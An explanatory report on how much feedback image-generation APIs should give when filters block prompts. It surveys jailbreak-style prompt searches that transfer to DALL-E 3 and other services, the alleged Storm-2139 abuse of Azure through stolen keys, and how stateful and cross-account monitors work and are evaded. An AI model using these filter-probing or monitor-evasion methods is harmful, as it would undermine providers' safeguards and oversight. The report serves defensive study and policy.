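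The prompts from the ShieldLM search also passed DALL-E 3's filters 84.0% of the time, although the researchers had not run any search on DALL-E 3 and didn't know how its filters worked. A prompt counted as passing if DALL-E 3 returned an image, and some of those images may have been tamer than the original request.

Preparing on other models can also reduce the number of queries needed to attack an image classifier. When Suya and colleagues gave an attack four other classifiers to prepare on, the average number of queries to the target fell from 2,317 to 117, and the attack still succeeded every time.

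*Mind the Gap* searches for prompts by trial and error, with up to 50 rounds of 20 candidates, but does not query the target during the search. The study tested its prompts on six combinations of prompt filter and image generator, and then on OpenAI's GPT-image-2, whose filters were unknown to the researchers. It reports that the prompts remained effective on GPT-image-2. Because that model was not used in the search, removing moderation_details from OpenAI's responses would not have changed which prompts the search produced.

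Attackers can imitate the kind of feedback that a provider withholds. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* describes a simulated defence that reports which of its three layers of checks caught each prompt. This is a substitute for the provider's moderation stage, and is more detailed than the real one. Its usefulness depends on how closely the simulation resembles the provider's filters, but the results from ShieldLM suggest that the resemblance doesn't have to be very close.

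Ma and colleagues' attack queried its target but needed little more than the images it returned. It searched for ordinary descriptions that a prompt filter has no obvious reason to block but that still produce violent or sexual images. On a commercial Stable Diffusion API, 50.5% of attempts succeeded, as judged by Gemma. The attack treated a rejection as a sign that the wording was too explicit, so a support code or category would have been helpful but unnecessary. Withholding reasons does nothing about prompts that pass the filter, because there is no block to explain.

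Withholding them could still hinder someone who searches directly on the service without a practice filter or judge model. That person would have to send more requests, which costs money and leaves the provider a longer record to examine. But the museum shop trying to sell a postcard of a sword has no research team or substitute filter either, so losing the reason may hurt it more than it would hurt a well-equipped attacker.

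## The lawsuit over abuse of Azure's image generator

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen keys to make thousands of forbidden pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E on Azure. Microsoft claims that reports of rejected prompts helped the group get past the service's safeguards. No court appears to have ruled on whether these allegations are true.

### From a stolen key to a court order

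Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using API keys stolen from its customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to generate prohibited content, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). The content included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft wrote in a May 2025 feature article that after it cancelled the first key, more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

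Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024. The case began under seal, according to the law firm Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), so the defendants had no public warning. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. According to a company spokesperson in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, Microsoft could redirect the site's traffic to its investigators and start gathering evidence early. The filings became public on January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Members of the group then began blaming one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers.

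On February 27, 2025, Microsoft filed the amended complaint, which names four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In a statement that day, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the company called the group Storm-2139 and divided its members into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the pictures. Microsoft had also identified a person in Illinois, but it dropped its claims against that person to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Three of the seven users it sued had apparently made nothing that broke its rules and may just have wanted free pictures.

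The legal claims cover computer misuse, copyright, trademarks, racketeering and two torts under Virginia law. Most of them depend on the stolen keys, so the case would have little bearing on someone who probed a filter through their own paid account. One copyright claim is more relevant to such probing, because Microsoft argues that its filtering software is a copyrighted work and that getting around the filters gave the defendants unlawful access to parts of it. For this claim, Microsoft seeks either its actual losses or $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

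By December 2026 no outcome beyond the early court orders seems to have become public. A judge can grant such orders without finally deciding whether the allegations are true. In July 2026, Microsoft's list of its cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, included the group under another name, FizzDogg. The entry mentions an order to seize domains but no judgment, arrest or conviction. The omission is probably evidence that there were none, because the list mentions arrests in one other case and prison sentences in another. Still, the court may have taken steps that neither Microsoft nor the press has reported, and any criminal investigation could be confidential.

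### What Microsoft says about rejected prompts

In paragraph 88 of the amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that the software the group gave its users detected and reported when Azure had rejected a prompt for violating the content policy. It claims that this feature and another, combined with the illegal access, enabled the defendants to "reverse engineer means of circumventing" its safeguards. In paragraph 93, Microsoft adds that the group's proxy, a server that relayed requests to Azure, logged the results of any content filtering when no image came back.

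Microsoft's investigators make the plausible claim that users repeatedly revised blocked prompts and shared what they learned. A rejection is more useful when shared, because others can avoid making the same request. The number of people involved is uncertain. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, but the sender was accusing rivals, and Microsoft published the email without confirming the number.

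It is much less clear what feedback the group received. Azure's filters sorted content into four categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels. But Microsoft describes the response to a blocked prompt only as an error, and the response to blocked output as a finish reason, "content_filter". The Azure error messages described earlier also lack a category. Microsoft doesn't say whether the "results" the proxy logged included a category or severity level, or only that content was blocked.

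CyberScoop described the allegation in the original complaint in stronger terms, writing that the software allowed the defendants to identify specific phrases that the filters had flagged. This would not necessarily require detailed feedback, because people can often work out which phrase caused a problem from a series of plain rejections, as mkcoder could have done with the name John Smith.

Even if Azure did return categories, the case couldn't show that they mattered more than the bare rejection. That would require comparing attempts made with and without the categories, and Microsoft doesn't even say how many prompts were rejected or how many attempts each success took. It also kept the prompts and images out of its filings to avoid spreading them further. That was reasonable, but it means outsiders can't trace how a rejection led to a new wording.

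Detecting and logging rejections is also ordinary. The museum shop's software would do both, and OpenAI recommends logging the details of blocks. If the allegation is right, the group used a normal feature of a well-built application for a bad purpose, and a provider couldn't remove that feature without also taking it away from the shop.

A generic error would probably have slowed the users only a little, since they could still have seen that no picture had arrived. Microsoft says its responses to the abuse included replacing the stolen keys, closing the bypasses the group had found and strengthening its safeguards. It doesn't mention making its error messages less informative, although it may have done so unannounced.

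### How Azure monitors customers

A filter judges one request, but Azure also examines what a customer does over time. Microsoft calls this abuse monitoring and describes four parts:

- **Content classification.** Classifiers look for harmful text and images in both prompts and outputs, and assign severity levels.
- **Detection of usage patterns.** Algorithms look for signs of abuse in a customer's behaviour, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is.
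- **Human review.** Authorised employees may examine flagged material and confirm or correct the automatic classification.
- **Notice and action.** Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed enough abuse. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, but Microsoft can suspend or end access if the abuse is severe, recurs or goes unaddressed.

To make this possible, Azure stores prompts and generated content for up to 30 days, separated by customer resource (the part of a customer's account that runs the service). Microsoft employees can read only what the monitoring system has flagged. Microsoft may let customers turn the monitoring off if they handle confidential data and have a low risk of misuse. Azure then stores none of their prompts or outputs.

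This system could detect someone probing the filter even if each block looked innocent on its own. But it attributes any pattern of abuse to a customer, and the customers in this case had only lost control of their keys.

Microsoft doesn't say whether abuse monitoring caught the group. In the company's feature article, the head of its AI incident team learned of the problem on a Friday afternoon in July. The complaint dates the alleged fraud from July 26, 2024, a Friday. This suggests that Microsoft noticed the abuse on July 26 and that the abuse may have started earlier. If so, the dates don't show whether the monitoring worked or how quickly.

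### When the account belongs to someone else

A stolen key can hide abuse among the owner's normal requests. Suppose the museum shop sends 2,000 requests a day and a thief adds 60, with these invented results:

| Requests | Total | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% |
| The thief's | 60 | 40 | 66.7% |
| Both, under the shop's key | 2,060 | 60 | 2.9% |

The thief would stand out on their own account, where two-thirds of their requests would be blocked. Under the shop's key, only 2.9% of all requests are blocked, which might be normal for a business that sells pictures of weapons. Monitoring could still reveal the thief, because the shop's daily blocks have tripled and their severity may have changed too. A museum shop that suddenly starts requesting sexual pictures of film stars should attract attention. But the monitoring has to compare the shop with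 its own past, because a fixed limit on the share of blocked requests could easily miss the change.

Using several stolen keys makes probing harder to detect. If a group spreads 400 blocked requests evenly over 20 keys, each account records only 20. Azure separates its records by customer, so connecting the 20 accounts takes an additional step. Microsoft evidently connected activity across several customers in this case, though it doesn't explain how. Detection is also harder when many people share one key, because their requests are mixed together and the sequence no longer shows how any one person was searching. Defences that look for probing in a user's sequence of requests would have both problems if they treated each key as one user.

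The response can also reach the wrong person. Microsoft's warning email goes to the account's owner, which helps if the owner then replaces the key but does nothing to deter the thief. Suspending the account would stop the thief but also shut down the museum shop, which is the victim. OpenAI suggests attaching an identifier for each end user. This helps with a shop's own customers, but a thief who calls the API directly could presumably omit the identifier or invent a new one each time.

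Replacing the key is more targeted, because it cuts off the thief but lets the owner keep using the service. Microsoft says the abuse would have continued beyond September 2024 if it had not invalidated and replaced the stolen credentials, and it expects the defendants would resume if they obtained more. The end date is a little uncertain, because elsewhere in the complaint Microsoft alleges that communications for the scheme continued until "at least January 2025 DATE". The word "DATE" appears to be a leftover placeholder.

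Stolen keys also undermine checks on who may become a customer. Microsoft already limited the Azure OpenAI Service to customers who met its criteria, and only approved customers could fully control the content filters. The group got in with keys stolen from companies that had met the criteria. A thief may also get any special treatment the key's owner has earned, such as looser filters or an exemption from monitoring, although Microsoft doesn't allege that this happened here.

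In the complaint, Microsoft says it doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all the keys, but according to its later article, customers had left them exposed on a public platform. Developers can do this by accident, for example by publishing code with a key still in it. Microsoft advises customers to check code before publishing it, to replace keys regularly, and preferably to switch from keys to Entra ID, its identity service. Customers who follow this advice are much harder to impersonate, but thieves can still use keys exposed by those who don't.

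## Proposals for giving reasons while limiting what probing learns

A provider can't tell from an API key who is using it, so most proposals for limiting what users can learn by probing apply to every customer. A provider could make its feedback less precise, release only explanations that reveal little, or watch for customers whose requests look like probing. It could also reserve fuller reasons for customers it has vetted. Researchers have tested several of these ideas, but mainly on image classifiers, loan models and language models, so the results only partly carry over to image-generation APIs.

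### Rounding, merging and batching

Suppose a description of the museum shop's sword scores 0.94 for violence and the shop tries three revisions. The filter blocks all four versions because none scores below the 0.70 threshold. The table shows what the shop would see if the provider rounded the scores to one decimal place, or reported only "high" for scores of 0.80 and above and "medium" for scores from 0.50 to 0.79.

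| Version | Exact score | Rounded score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.9 | High |
| First revision | 0.92 | 0.9 | High |
| Second revision | 0.88 | 0.9 | High |
| Third revision | 0.73 | 0.7 | Medium |

Both methods hide the first two improvements, of 0.02 and 0.06, but reveal the third, of 0.21. Rounding probably protects a filter better against altered pictures than against reworded prompts, because a new word can move a score much further than an altered pixel can.

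Most of the evidence on rounding comes from attacks that copy a model by collecting a service's answers and building an imitation from them. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), rounding scores to three or four decimal places severely undermined the attack on most types of model but had no effect on regression trees, which predict a number by following a series of simple tests. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that rounding to two decimals did almost nothing to stop a newer method, and that rounding to one decimal weakened it without defeating it. This is only indirect evidence about probing, because a copied filter doesn't produce forbidden pictures, although an attacker could practise on it. It does suggest that rounding that stops one attack may not stop another.

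Rounded scores would be nearly as useful to the shop, which mostly needs to know what the filter objected to. The shop can tell that from a violence score of 0.9 about as well as from one of 0.94.

Merging categories has a bigger drawback. If a provider replaced its codes for violence, sexual content and celebrities with a single code for "unsafe content", an attacker would have less idea of what to change, but so would the shop. The experiments described earlier don't show how much this would hinder the attacker, because they didn't test the effect of knowing the category separately. Merging probably does the least harm when the merged categories have the same fix. A developer would respond to violence and graphic violence in much the same way, by asking for a milder picture. Imagen's code for "Celebrity or child" is a worse combination, because a developer might remove a name to fix a celebrity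 block but change a setting to fix a child block.

A provider could also report one result for a whole batch, as OpenAI did when it returned a single error for a request for six pictures. This hides which picture caused the block only if the provider also withholds the pictures that passed, so honest customers would lose those pictures too. If each picture from a harmless prompt had an independent 5% chance of being blocked, a batch of six would fail about 26% of the time. An attacker could avoid the restriction by requesting one picture at a time.

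### Noise and misleading scores

Adding random noise to a score can hide even a fairly large difference between prompts, but a user can average out the noise by repeating the requests. Suppose two versions of the sword prompt score 0.84 and 0.81, and the provider adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score it reports. If a user requests one score for each version, the two will appear in the wrong order about 34% of the time. If the user averages 25 scores for each, this falls to about 2%. A reliable comparison would therefore take about 50 requests instead of 2.

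Researchers have also added noise to the input before the classifier processes it. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested this defence against eight attacks on image classifiers and found that even a small amount of noise neutralised most query-based attacks. The defence takes one extra line of code and no retraining. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) analyses the same defence mathematically, including against attackers who adapt to the noise, but does not cover attacks prepared on a substitute model.

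Adding noise to the input can also change the classifier's decision. *Closing the Gap* (2023) gives an example in which input noise raised accuracy under a strong attack by almost 13% but lowered accuracy on the classifier's ordinary task by almost 30%. In an image API, the same photograph of a sword might pass one day and fail the next. Adding noise only to the reported score would avoid this problem, as long as the filter used the real score to decide.

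*Closing the Gap* proposes a defence that depends on the classifier's confidence, because attacks have to explore inputs on which confidence is low, while confidence is high for most genuine inputs. Inputs from the customers who most need a reason may get high confidence less often. For example, a museum sword that the filter misclassifies as violent content could easily be a low-confidence input.

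Because attackers can average out random noise, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, propose returning deliberately misleading scores instead. An attack on an image classifier often tries to shrink the gap between the two highest scores, which they call f. Their defence replaces the real scores p with altered scores p̃, which produce a different gap, f̃. It chooses the altered scores by solving this problem:

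minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩, subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ ξ

Here ∇f and ∇f̃ are the directions in which changing the picture increases the real gap and the reported gap fastest. The expression in angle brackets is negative when the two directions oppose each other, and an attacker who follows the reported scores then tends to move the wrong way. The limit ξ keeps the altered scores close to the real ones, and the defence never changes which label comes first. Averaging doesn't help the attacker, because the alteration isn't random. Javeri and colleagues tested the defence on two image datasets against four attacks, and report that it protected better than earlier defences with no loss of accuracy.

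The museum shop would have good reason to object, because the altered scores could also mislead a developer who rewords a prompt and watches the score to find a way past the filter. The shop would probably be better off with no score than with a deliberately misleading one.

### True explanations that reveal little

An explanation can be accurate without revealing a model's exact decision boundary. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents Faithful Defense, a method for choosing such explanations. Its main example is lending, where banks want to keep their models secret but US law entitles rejected applicants to a specific reason.

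Faithful Defense works on decision sets, which are lists of rules such as "income below $5,000" or "no job and no savings". The model rejects an applicant who meets every condition of at least one rule. The most direct explanation would quote that rule, but doing so reveals part of the model. Faithful Defense adds conditions that are true of the applicant, so "income below $5,000" might become "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". Everyone who fits this description would be rejected, but the applicant can't tell from it that people over 20 with the same income would be too.

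Suppose an image filter blocks any close-up of a weapon, and 80 of the provider's past requests matched that rule. The sword request also mentions velvet and an indoor setting. Of the 80 requests, 50 are indoors, 9 include velvet and 3 have both, so the explanation "a close-up of a weapon, indoors, with velvet" is true but describes only those 3.

An explanation is faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the request matched. Faithful Defense adds further conditions, up to a set limit, choosing those that leave the fewest matching records in the training data. A fast version adds one condition at a time, picking whichever excludes the most remaining records. It is guaranteed to exclude at least 63% as many records as the best possible set of conditions. The method also reuses an earlier explanation whenever one fits, so that repeated requests reveal less.

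Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets, with 480 to 10,459 records. A simulated attacker could send up to 2,000 queries and trained a copy of the model on the answers. The method's explanations covered fewer rejected cases than either the original rules or rules with randomly chosen conditions added. As a result, the attacker's copy was usually less accurate on the two larger datasets, and sometimes about as inaccurate as if the bank had explained nothing. The advantage was less clear on the smallest dataset. The fast version of the method usually took less than a tenth of a second per explanation.

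The researchers also tested LIME, a popular method that approximates a model's behaviour around a single case. When they treated LIME's explanations as rules, the rules wrongly rejected 3.3% to 19.8% of the cases the real model accepted. The rate for Faithful Defense was always zero. An image API that asks a language model to guess why a filter blocked something could make similar mistakes.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that their method could help companies explain why they rejected advertisements or social media posts, but they tested it only on loans. Their datasets had between 11 and 23 features, such as credit history, whereas an image classifier typically works from thousands of pixels and has no readable rules to quote. The method might suit simpler parts of a filter, such as combinations of blocked words and account settings. The attacker in the experiments also wanted to copy the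 whole model, while someone probing an image filter may need only one prompt that gets past it.

The bigger problem for the museum shop is that the method is not meant to show customers what to change. If the shop read "a close-up of a weapon, indoors, with velvet", it might remove the velvet cushion and be surprised when the request was blocked again. Zhong and colleagues deliberately exclude advice on changing the outcome, partly because it would reveal which features the model uses. Their explanations could still help customers check the facts or appeal, but developers usually want a reason so they can fix the request.

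### Detecting a search in progress

Instead of limiting each answer, a provider can look for a suspicious sequence of requests. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for image classifiers on this principle. Attacks on classifiers usually send many slightly different copies of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. The detector works in five steps:

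1. It stores each user's recent queries for a limited time or up to a limited number.
2. A neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers.
3. For each new picture, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same user and calculates their average distance from it.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags a possible attack.
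5. The provider bans the account, either immediately or after a delay that makes it harder to tell which query gave the attacker away. The detector then clears the stored history.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested the detector on small images from a standard dataset, with a classifier that returned only labels. They let each attack continue after a detection and counted the detections, since the attacker would have lost an account each time.

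| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES with queries disguised by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Attack using a substitute classifier | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The detector made the attacks more expensive but not impossible. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the best attack tested would have cost about $20 without the defence. If the detector stored the last 10,000 queries, an attacker avoiding all detection with a single account would have needed about 970,000 queries, costing roughly $1,500. If it instead stored every query for 100 hours, the attack would have taken more than a year.

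The results depend on the classifier returning labels without scores. In an appendix, Chen, Carlini and Wagner describe an attack that uses scores to keep its queries further apart, and report that it succeeded against their detector. A provider that relies on this kind of detection therefore has another reason to withhold scores. Detection also fails if someone prepares the attack entirely on another model.

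False alarms are the main problem for honest users. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. At that rate, a customer who sent 2,000 pictures a day would trigger about two false alarms daily, and the proposed penalty is a ban. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. The museum shop could be especially prone to false alarms, because someone designing a postcard may try 60 versions of the same sword. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, mathematically analysed the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, and derived upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch.

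Some later detectors reject the suspicious query instead of banning the account, and compare queries across all users instead of within each account. *Blacklight* (2020) does both. Rejecting only the query suits the museum shop better, because a false alarm blocks one picture instead of the whole account. Comparing queries across users makes opening more accounts less useful to an attacker. Later work, including *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), found that adapted attacks could still evade such detectors.

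### From classifiers to generative services

A detector that needs 50 similar queries before it can flag an attack would miss a prompt search that succeeds after ten. *Proactive detection of query based adversarial scenarios in NLP systems* applies stateful detection to text classifiers and reports a detection rate of over 99.9%. That figure comes from the developers' own tests against existing attacks.

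Recent work on language models adds other signals. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. It judges each prompt separately at first, then also examines how the prompts relate to one another once a session contains enough of them. It works on one session at a time, which *Magnet* (2026) describes as a serious weakness because someone can spread a harmful project over many sessions that each look harmless. *Magnet* recommends tracking what a user has gradually enabled the system to produce.

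Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that looks across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and clusters it with similar requests from other users. If a cluster gathers enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together. This could address a problem in the Azure case, where the group allegedly used keys from several customers.

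The researchers tested the monitor on simulated cyberattacks hidden among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor that looked at one conversation at a time. Both refused 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The gain is modest, and a business would find the false alarms hard to accept. At that rate, the monitor would refuse about 29 of the museum shop's 2,000 daily requests.

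Six people who could see how the monitor worked spent two months trying to defeat it. Brown and colleagues found that it also caught repeated attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because people reused variants of the same approach even after switching accounts. Someone probing an image filter might leave similar traces by rewording requests for the same forbidden subject. But comparable tests on image generators are hard to find, and Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide the evidence.

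Monitoring across accounts also reduces customers' privacy, because the provider has to compare each customer's prompts with other customers' prompts. A provider that keeps customers' data separate, as Azure does, would have to loosen that protection or accept gaps in what it can detect.

A provider could use detection of probing to decide how much feedback to give. It might return the stage and category of a block by default, but switch to a generic error after a long run of similar blocked requests. An honest developer would get a useful reason for the first few failures, when it helps most. These studies did not test this design, and a short search could still succeed before the switch.

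### Fuller reasons for some customers

A provider could give everyone a category and reserve scores or written explanations for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Parts of this system already exist. Google restricts access to a setting for its text models that turns off automatic blocking but keeps the safety ratings, and Microsoft has let only approved Azure customers fully control their content filters. In both cases, customers mainly gain looser filtering, and any additional feedback comes with it.

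Verification requires time and paperwork from honest developers. A large design company could probably manage this, but a museum shop making a few postcards might not qualify or might not think it worth the effort. An attacker could also pass the checks or steal a key from someone who had. The provider could reduce the risk from stolen keys by showing fuller reasons only on a website with a separate login. Someone with a stolen key could then generate images and see basic errors, but not the fuller reasons.

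Developers could also get a fuller answer by appealing a block. OpenAI and Black Forest Labs already invite developers to report mistaken blocks with a request ID, though they may not receive an explanation. A person who reviewed the sword postcard could confirm that the filter had made a mistake and perhaps correct it for future customers, but probably only after the visitor who wanted the postcard had left.

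The delay also makes appeals safer, because nobody could run a search of 2.7 million queries that way. But some prompt searches average fewer than ten attempts per success, so a provider that answered ten detailed appeals a month from one customer could still help an attacker. Reviewers would need to notice when someone kept appealing about the same forbidden subject.

### How much should stay secret

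*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) argues that a filter shouldn't depend on secrecy. Stability AI had released the filter's code but hid the 17 concepts the filter looked for by publishing them only as lists of numbers. The researchers worked out what many of the numbers stood for and found that the filter was easy to bypass. They concluded that "security by obscurity is rarely warranted" and that developers should document their safety features and their limitations. The secrecy had misled honest users most, because they couldn't tell what the filter failed to cover. The paper adds that hidden lists could be used for censorship.

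Chen, Carlini and Wagner take the opposite approach for their detector. They keep the network that compares pictures secret, because an attacker who had it could design queries that the network would treat as unrelated. They claim only that secrecy makes an attack harder, not that it makes one impossible. Zhong and colleagues likewise accept that an attacker with enough queries will eventually copy a model, and they aim to delay this.

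The disagreement arises partly because the arguments concern different products. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion's filter and study it for as long as they liked, so hiding the concepts was unlikely to work for long. An image API runs on the provider's computers, and outsiders can study its filter only by sending requests, which the provider can count, charge for and refuse. The provider can therefore keep secrets for longer, and raising the cost of each request is a more realistic defence.

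It would be difficult to build a filter that fully withstands informed users. The strict classifier that stopped most of Chen, Lin and colleagues' attacks also flagged most harmless literary or indirect descriptions. Until filters improve, a provider that keeps nothing about its filter secret may have to either allow more forbidden images or block more harmless requests.

A provider could publish its block categories and the known limits of its filters, as the Stable Diffusion researchers recommend, while keeping the detector's inner workings secret. Knowing the category of a block helps the museum shop and is probably less useful to a skilled attacker, who can practise on other filters and lose only a few percentage points of success. Details of how the detector works would be very useful to someone trying to evade it, but almost useless to the shop.

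Whether raising attackers' costs justifies further secrecy depends on who the attackers are. A bored individual may give up if a search costs $1,500 instead of $20. A group that shares its successful prompts, as Microsoft alleges the Azure group did, has to pay for the search only once.
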